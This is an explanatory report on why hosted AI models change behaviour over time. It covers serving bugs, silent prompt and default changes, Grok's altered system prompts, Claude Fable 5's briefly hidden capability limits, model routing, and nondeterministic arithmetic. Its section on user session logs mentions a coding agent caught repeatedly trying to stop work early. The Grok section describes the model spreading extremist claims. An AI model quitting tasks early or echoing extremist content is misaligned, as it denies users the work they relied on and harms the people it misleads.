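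Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that affected different models on different equipment. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of processor (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needed its own optimisations.

From 5 August, Anthropic's routing system mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made this far more common. The error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ (2025) also reports. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The error was rarer on other hosts, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and less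 than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

**Corrupted output.** On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPU servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

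**Missing tokens.** The TPU software used an approximate search to find the most probable next tokens quickly. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes the best token was dropped from consideration. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper bug in the approximate search, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

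Anthropic's report doesn't give the share of requests affected by either of the TPU bugs. It gives 16% for the routing error, but that is hard to convert into a share of decisions. If an insurer's agent made a dozen requests per claim, and each independently had a 16% chance of being misrouted, 88% of claims in that hour would have included at least one misrouted request. But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation probably went there too. The share of claims affected would then be closer to 16%, with more misrouted requests in each. In either case, a misrouted request would not necessarily have changed the decision on the claim.

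### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs

Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can miss them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for this situation, in which a failing system produces the same measurements as a healthy one. The paper calls the blindness "incidental" if a suitable test was possible but nobody had put it in place. Both this case and the GPT-4o update seem incidental, since both companies later said they were adding evaluations that could catch such faults. Anthropic also decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, where the routing error had occurred.

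Privacy rules also slowed the engineers. Anthropic restricts its staff's access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects an insurer's customers, whose claim files pass through the system, but it kept the engineers from examining many of the failures they needed to reproduce. The same restriction would also affect the provider's investigation of a single claim if the ombudsman asked for one.

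The symptoms were also confusing because the bugs affected different platforms at different rates, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether the engineers had switched on debugging tools. When complaints rose on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It also had to separate real faults from the usual complaints that models are getting worse, which Willison (2025) noted often turn out to be unfounded.

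The public record lagged behind the bugs. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) lists a notice dated 29 August that concerned only Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. Two days later, when the routing error peaked, a deployer using Sonnet 4 would have found nothing in that notice about its model. Its requests succeeded and carried the right model name. Strange characters in the answers could have alerted it to the corrupted output, but misrouting produced no comparable sign.

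Anthropic gave dates for the Sonnet 4 problem on 9 September, 35 days after it began. The notice, part of Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), said the problem affected "a small percentage" of requests and ended on 4 September. The full report, published on 17 September, included the 16% figure and gave 18 September as the date the routing fix finished rolling out. An insurer that had reviewed only the claims decided up to 4 September might have stopped too early.

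Even with the full report, a deployer can use the model, host and date only to identify which claims were at risk, not which requests went wrong. Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. That addresses a suspicion about its motives, but a customer whose claim went to the wrong server needs to know what happened to that request.

### Confirmed changes in 2026

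Providers have continued to confirm changes of this kind. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February, so users who chose longer reasoning got less of it under the same label. The release notes describe the error in an entry dated 4 February, so someone checking a decision from late January can now find the cause. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had confirmed technical causes for a new round of complaints about Claude Code.

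A change in thinking time can affect a model's safety as well as its accuracy. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that included varying shares of subtly harmful answers. The model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off, but with reasoning on it looked unchanged until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful. A safety test run at one reasoning setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves at another. The GPT-5.2 error may not have had this effect, though, because even a short burst of reasoning hid most of the shift in Kaplan's model.

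Some announced updates have also reached API customers without a new model name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February and GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, in both ChatGPT and the API. The release notes give the dates and describe better style and quality, but they don't name a snapshot. An insurer with exact timestamps could tell whether a claim was processed before or after an update, but it couldn't tell from a promise of "more measured" responses whether the new version would read a plumber's report differently.

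Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one API name that OpenAI could point to a different model. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Kaplan cautions that neither this study nor the earlier comparisons of deployed models report the smallest change their methods could reliably detect.

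## Changes to system prompts, default settings and safety filters

A provider can change how a model behaves without retraining it or breaking anything in the serving system. One sentence added to the system prompt can shift the probability of every token that follows. A default setting, such as how long the model should reason, applies whenever the user hasn't chosen a value. If the insurer's provider had changed a prompt, a default or a safety filter between March and October, the re-sent claim would have gone to a different system, even though the model's weights were the same.

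### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026 many users of Claude Code complained that the tool had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's internal tests had found medium effort slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box and made the setting more prominent in later versions, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic now calls the change the wrong tradeoff.

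The next change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can use its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic also caches recently processed input to avoid processing it again. When a session sits idle, the cache expires and the model has to reprocess the whole history. To shorten that history, Anthropic meant Claude Code to drop the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was lost. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.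 Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, and weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the instruction had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April. The post doesn't name the evaluation or specify whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points.

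According to Anthropic, none of this affected its API, so an insurer that had written its own harness would not have been affected. But the changes did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and might have affected an insurer that had used it to build its claims agent.

### Why overlapping changes looked like noise

Each change affected different people at different times. In early April, one user might have been working at medium effort in a fresh session, while another had chosen high effort but triggered the bug by resuming a session after a break. A third might have done neither and noticed nothing. Together, their reports looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback.

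Anthropic's own staff couldn't reproduce the problems either. Many of them used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public builds. The faulty code had already passed human and automated review and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later ran its AI reviewer on the same code, and the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

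A drop as small as 3% is hard to detect without a large test. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 2,900 independent tasks on each version. Few individual users run a test that large, and their tasks change from week to week.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a rival explanation, that users had grown used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws. That was a reasonable guess, and it may explain some of the complaints. The article appeared on 16 April, the day the word limit took effect. Anthropic had already found and fixed the caching bug when Axios asked about the complaints, and it pointed to a 6 March post explaining how to change the effort setting.

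### What users' session logs added

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer, and some users analysed theirs. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed the best-known complaint on GitHub, a site for sharing code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that the tool could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that her audit covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

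The same counts appear in a report that benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted on GitHub. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from the logs of the engineer Ben Vanik. It measures what the agent did before it changed a file:

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
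| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The report also estimates the length of the model's reasoning, even for sessions in which the reasoning text was missing. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, a string of characters whose length correlated at 0.97 with the length of the reasoning where the logs contained both. By this estimate, the median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month and 560 in the first days of March.

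The report ties the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning, which reached all the logged sessions between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that the change affected only what users saw. The report's figures support his claim, because the estimated length of the reasoning had already fallen by three-quarters before the change. It was about 600 characters afterwards.

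Cherny offered two other causes. On 9 February Anthropic made "adaptive thinking", which lets the model set how long it thinks, the default, and in early March it made medium effort the default. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a decline that began in mid-February, and Anthropic's April account doesn't mention it. The logs are therefore evidence that something besides the three acknowledged changes altered the tool's behaviour.

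That evidence is suggestive at best, because Vanik's work changed too. He ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and ten or more in March, across ten projects, and his API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The percentages in the table imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and roughly 14,900 in the worst one. A different mix of projects could explain some of the drop in reading. The report also emphasizes that a script caught the agent trying to stop work early 173 times after 8 March and never before. But it describes the script as a response to the trouble, so the earlier zero may only mean that these attempts weren't yet being counted.

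Other users disagreed about the cause. One wrote in the thread that turning off adaptive thinking and raising the effort restored the old performance, but the report's author had done both and still saw the problem. Another commenter pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code that showed no decline.

Even so, Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. Many others had nothing left to check, because Claude Code deletes old sessions after a few weeks by default. The report notes that anyone who hadn't changed this setting or made backups "has only memories to go off of". According to Claude Code's changelog, until 10 April a bug could also make the program ignore a longer retention period under some settings and delete history after 30 days. McCanna adds in *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking* that the saved "thinking"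 is a summary, so an insurer that kept every session would still not have the reasoning that led to a decision.

### The release notes and the later account

Before April's admission, Anthropic's executives had defended the company's openness. As Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports, they attributed the trouble to changes meant to reduce delays and token use, and said the public changelog had covered them. Comparing the release notes with the later account gives a mixed result:

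| Change | Introduced | In the notes? | Reversed or fixed | In the notes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | 4 March | Yes | 7 April for some customers, about 22 April for others | Yes |
| Old reasoning dropped every turn | 26 March | No | 10 April | No |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 April | No | 20 April | No |

The lower effort setting was therefore an announced change. The other two were silent updates until Anthropic gave their dates on 23 April. The notes for the 20 April release list more than twenty items, including one about the alignment of Devanagari script, but not the removal of the word limit.

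The later account is not fully accurate either. In it, Anthropic says it reversed the effort change on 7 April and had resolved everything by 20 April. But the 7 April release raised the default only for business customers and people paying through the API or a cloud host. Individual subscribers on Pro and Max stayed on medium effort until version 2.1.117, the first release after the 20 April one. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) confirms that their default changed that week. An auditor who relied on the 7 April date would wrongly treat about two weeks of those subscribers' work as unaffected.

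The harness can also override a pinned model. According to its notes for 4 March, Anthropic removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude Code on its own API, and users who had pinned either model were automatically moved to Opus 4.6. A user who missed that line would have thought the pin still held.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It did not promise to list each prompt change publicly.

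### Grok's system prompt in May and July 2025

The most conspicuous prompt changes have involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy.

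Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that someone had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. This time it promised to introduce stricter checks, have a team monitor Grok around the clock, and publish the system prompts on GitHub.

xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Grok offered its own account of the instructions it had received, but a model can invent such an account as easily as anything else. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not clarified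 whether the same prompt change was responsible. Outsiders had two alarming outputs and one admitted change, with no way to connect them.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, outdated instructions in that code had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

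### What published prompts let outsiders check

In May 2025 xAI and Anthropic were among the few large AI companies that made their system prompts public, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Publication lets anyone read the prompts and object to them. If the company keeps the old versions available, people can also compare the wording on two dates.

An outsider can't confirm that the published prompt was the one in use when a particular answer appeared. In the May incident, an employee who could bypass the review could presumably also have left the public copy unchanged. A published prompt may also omit instructions that other code adds before the request reaches the model.

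Outsiders can check more when the prompt comes with software on their own computers. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.190* (2026), for example, lists wording changes in several of the tool's built-in prompts between two releases in June. Such comparisons can reveal unannounced edits, but they need careful interpretation. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found brevity instructions in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the 25-word limit, so Anthropic may have removed that limit but kept other brevity instructions.

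People can also know a prompt's exact wording without knowing its effect. Anthropic wrote the word limit, tested it for weeks and still missed the 3% drop it caused on a coding evaluation. Outsiders reading the same two sentences would have had little chance of predicting that drop.

A system prompt can also contain some of a model's safety protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, while it worked on a fix in training. Updates to that prompt don't apply to the API, so a company that built a counselling service on it would have had to write its own protections.

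### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, but adds extra safeguards. If a request to Fable touches on dangerous biology or hacking, a filter visibly reroutes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic at first handled requests about building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for large training runs, differently.

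Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original passage from the 319-page system card. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not switch to another model. Instead, it would make Fable less effective by methods such as these:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives.
- *Steering vectors* are patterns added to the model's internal activity as it computes, which push its output towards or away from some behaviour.
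- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of weights, often additional ones, and leaves most or all of the original weights alone.

None of these would show up in a published system prompt or in the model name. The fine-tuning method also makes "unchanged weights" ambiguous, since the original file can stay identical while a small add-on alters the answers.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the same passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended one. The 0.03% is an average across all organisations. If they all sent equal amounts of traffic, the limits would have affected at least 30% of requests from the affected organisations. AI developers probably send more traffic than most, which would lower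 that share, but the limits could still have affected them regularly.

Anthropic imposed the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and because its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic later explained the secrecy. According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must be robust against people who probe it for a way around. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

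That argument has some force, because a broad visible filter interrupts many people who are doing nothing wrong, and Anthropic warned of more false positives when it switched to one. But a hidden limit keeps the people who experience false positives from recognising them, and those people are best placed to report them. Outsiders could not have tested the claim that there were very few false positives.

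In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes the problem as a customer who runs a small travel site and trains his own models to rank search results. If Claude gave him bad advice about those models, he couldn't know whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. Anthropic's examples all concerned much larger projects, so his work may never have triggered the limits. But neither he nor anyone later investigating a fault in his product could find out whether it had.

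The criticism also came from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Mowshowitz considered it legitimate for Anthropic to restrict frontier development but a serious mistake to hide the restriction. The distinction matters for accountability because a customer can record and contest a refusal, but may build on a deliberately weakened answer that looks like an ordinary one.

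Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after release, and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did for biology and hacking, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the relevant passages of the system card. The card's changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, but readers must rely on copies and quotations for the original wording.

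On 1 July Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, which Facchini uses as an example of version drift. Within about three weeks, the name "Claude Fable 5" had referred to a system with hidden limits, one with a visible fallback and one with a new filter. Anthropic does sometimes use different names to mark a difference in safeguards, as it did with Fable and Mythos, which have the same weights, and again in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But it did not rename Fable 5 when its safeguards changed.

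### Automatic routing between models

Fable's visible fallback is a form of routing. Consumer chatbots also route requests to save money or time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, partly based on the request's estimated difficulty. Two people could ask "GPT-5" similar questions and get answers from different models.

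When a safety filter triggers on Fable, Opus 4.8 takes over. The switch can make a large difference: an Anthropic executive told Fortune that Fable scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8. Anthropic has promised to show users every such switch. Another kind of routing, in Claude Code, is less visible. InfoQ reports users' complaints that Claude Code delegates parts of a task to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expect, and that this appears only in detailed logs. One user said that a person working interactively notices a drop in quality and fixes it, while an automated pipeline may carry the error through several more tasks before anyone corrects it.

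Providers usually disclose only the name of the model family. Abraham and Bucknall found that consumer chatbots don't identify the dated snapshot behind an answer. If a claims handler pasted a water-damage file into one, she couldn't even tell whether a router had sent her next question to a different model without a notice of the switch.

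## Why identical requests get different answers

Even if the provider could prove that the weights, system prompt, filters, settings and serving software had not changed since March, the insurer could re-send the water-damage claim in October and get a different answer.

Part of the variation in answers to identical requests is deliberate, because the serving software samples tokens at random at any temperature above 0. The rest comes from small rounding differences, which can change an answer even at a temperature of 0.

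### The order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, illustrates this with three digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 gives 1,253.4, which doesn't fit, so the computer keeps 1,250. Because any addition can lose digits this way, the order of the additions affects the total:

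```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The effect is usually much smaller. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, took eight numbers that add up to zero and summed them in a random order 10,000 times. It got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

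### Parallel threads and batch size

The older explanation for numerical nondeterminism was parallel computing. A GPU works on many cores at once. If each core adds its part to a running total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an *atomic add*, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. In a post about the company's article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Willison (2025) admits that he had believed this too.

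A language model's *forward pass*, the computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, typically uses no atomic adds, which give different results from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, using floating-point numbers and cores running in parallel, and got exactly the same result every time. Parallel execution and floating-point arithmetic therefore can't cause the variation on their own.

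A server processes requests together in groups, called *batches*, to use its chips more efficiently. The size of a batch varies with how busy the server is, and the software divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for that size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a server adds four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for one request. If that request is alone, the software splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, which gives (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are three other requests, both units have enough work without splitting the sum, so one unit adds the numbers from left to right, which gives ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The two totals are equal in ordinary arithmetic but may differ in their last digits on a computer.

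A server that processed exactly the same batch twice would return the same results. But a customer can't see or control the rest of the batch, so from outside the results look random. Only the shape of the batch affects the arithmetic, so other customers' text doesn't leak into the answer. According to Thinking Machines Lab, results also vary with the batch on CPUs and TPUs. The wording of the insurer's March denial may therefore have depended partly on how busy the provider's servers were that afternoon, which the insurer couldn't log.

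### From a rounding difference to a different text

A change in the last digits of a token's probability usually has no effect. But when two tokens are almost tied for first place, a tiny shift can swap them, and the rest of the text can change as well.

Thinking Machines Lab showed this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they began to differ: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company repeated the test with software that fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

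In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how long two runs of the same requests produce identical text. They sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again at six per second. Many pairs of answers matched for hundreds of tokens, and some for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching text.

When a model's wording changes between runs, its final answer often stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always taking the most probable token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the text on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 484 texts and 16 answers. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an audit of accuracy alone would not have shown that its answers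 to about one problem in 40 depended on the load.

Whether rounding differences can change the verdict on a claim depends on how the model reaches it. If the model gave its verdict as the first token, with a 70% probability for "deny" and 30% for "approve", rounding differences would be far too small to reverse the order. But if it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, there are many points where two tokens could be almost equally likely and rounding could change which one it picks. A different word early in the reasoning could then change how the model interprets the plumber's report.

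### How batch-invariant serving works

*Batch invariance* means that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. To achieve it, Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three operations in the forward pass that add up long lists of numbers. Operations that treat each number separately were already batch-invariant.

*Normalisation* rescales the numbers that represent a token, which involves averaging their squares. The software normally gives each token to one core, so the order of addition stays the same however many tokens there are. When there are fewer tokens than cores, splitting each sum among the idle cores is faster but changes the order. The simplest batch-invariant version leaves those cores idle, which adds little time because small batches finish quickly anyway.

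In matrix multiplication, the software cuts the result into tiles and gives each tile to a core. For small batches, fast software may split each sum between cores or switch to a different chip instruction, and either change can alter the order in which the numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab instead used one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

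*Attention* lets a model draw on earlier tokens when processing a new one. It is the hardest operation to fix because its sums run over the whole text, which the server may process in pieces. To save work, the server caches intermediate results for earlier tokens. Suppose it adds in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Handling all 128 tokens together takes only four, so the order of addition is different. The batch-invariant version puts the new tokens' results into the cache first, then treats everything as one sequence.

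Long texts also need splitting between cores, or attention becomes very slow. The usual software splits a text into enough pieces to keep the chip busy, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, or into fewer pieces on a busier server. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces rather than the number, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

### What deterministic serving costs

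The first batch-invariant version was slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, it took 55 seconds to finish a job that took 26 seconds with the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Better attention code cut the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds.

Twelve days later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34%. In one of its tests, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced the same one. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

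vLLM and SGLang now both support batch invariance but leave it off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page describes the feature as a beta and lists supported hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, along with several dozen tested models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. Operators can turn the mode on in SGLang with a single flag.

The slowdown can be much larger on a busy system with several GPUs. Xin and colleagues found that each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long to generate in SGLang's deterministic mode as in its normal mode, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

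One customer's request for a deterministic answer can also slow down other customers' requests. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, which generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When just one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower software, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. A provider that offered determinism as an option would have to run those requests separately or slow down every request batched with them.

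Several systems published in 2026 try to avoid this. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, recomputes it in fixed-size groups and discards tokens that don't match. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. BlockLock also fixes the shape of the batch, without changing the arithmetic. Detent keeps the fast programs for each operation but prevents the batch from affecting which one the server uses.

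| System | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Grows with the share of requests that need determinism |
| CoRun | 32.6 ms per step in one test, against 19.4 ms for normal serving and 88.4 ms for batch-invariant serving |
| BlockLock | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency than normal vLLM |
| Detent | 4% to 17% more time per token than normal serving |

These figures come from the systems' own developers, who used different models and workloads, so they don't give a fair ranking. Detent's speed also depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. One test took more than four times as long with settings meant for a different workload. Even so, a provider that refuses deterministic serving because it would double the cost has a weaker case than in 2025, though Detent was tested only on models with up to 70 billion parameters and may not work as well on the bigger systems behind commercial APIs.

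The deterministic modes don't always deliver identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that batch size is only one of the things a server varies. The server may also process a prompt in chunks of different sizes, reuse cached results from an earlier request, or recompute text that it originally generated token by token. The paper defines a system as deterministic only if none of these variations changes a single bit of the model's output scores.

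When Qin and colleagues applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched on every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched on every comparison with one attention program, but with another it matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and recomputed text. On Gemma3-4B, both modes produced mismatches in every category. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so an operator has to check the particular model as well as the setting. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, which has a machine-checked proof of determinism. It matched on all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

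### Seeds, temperature zero and fingerprints

Customers of a hosted model can't switch on batch invariance themselves. Some APIs have offered them a temperature of 0, a seed and a system fingerprint as controls. A seed fixes the random draws, but the probabilities behind them may still shift slightly.

A *system fingerprint* is a code in the response that identifies the configuration of the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who keep the seed and all other parameters the same. The fingerprint changes when a customer changes the request parameters or OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers. OpenAI warns that there is still a small chance of a different response even when the parameters and fingerprint match. A changed fingerprint is therefore a useful warning, but matching fingerprints don't show that the servers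 did the same arithmetic.

Microsoft describes the seed on its Azure service as a preview feature that doesn't guarantee determinism, and says longer outputs are generally less repeatable. This is expected because each extra token is another chance of a near-tie between candidate tokens. The documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications, also describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort.

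These controls are becoming less common. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer asked what could replace OpenAI's deprecated seed parameter. Another user replied that the seed had become pointless because the models' predictions themselves varied between runs, and suggested setting top_p so low that only the most probable token remains. That no longer works on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5. According to OpenRouter, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores top_p.

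A deployer can't turn off the deliberate sampling on such models, so it can't measure the numerical variation separately. Resampling the March claim in October would show the total variation in the answers, but not how much of it the provider intended.

### A study of shared endpoints

Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. Before the main runs, they preregistered how reliable the judge had to be, so they couldn't adjust the pass mark after seeing the results. The judge failed, and they instead published *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, an audit of the failure and what it showed about how repeatable hosted models are.

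In the decisive test, the judge had to rank ten candidates in each of 100 requests. Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests again, byte for byte, at least 24 hours later. They required 99 of the 100 rankings to match, but only 78 did. The records showed no sign of a problem, since every request had succeeded and the model name and other metadata were the same on both days.

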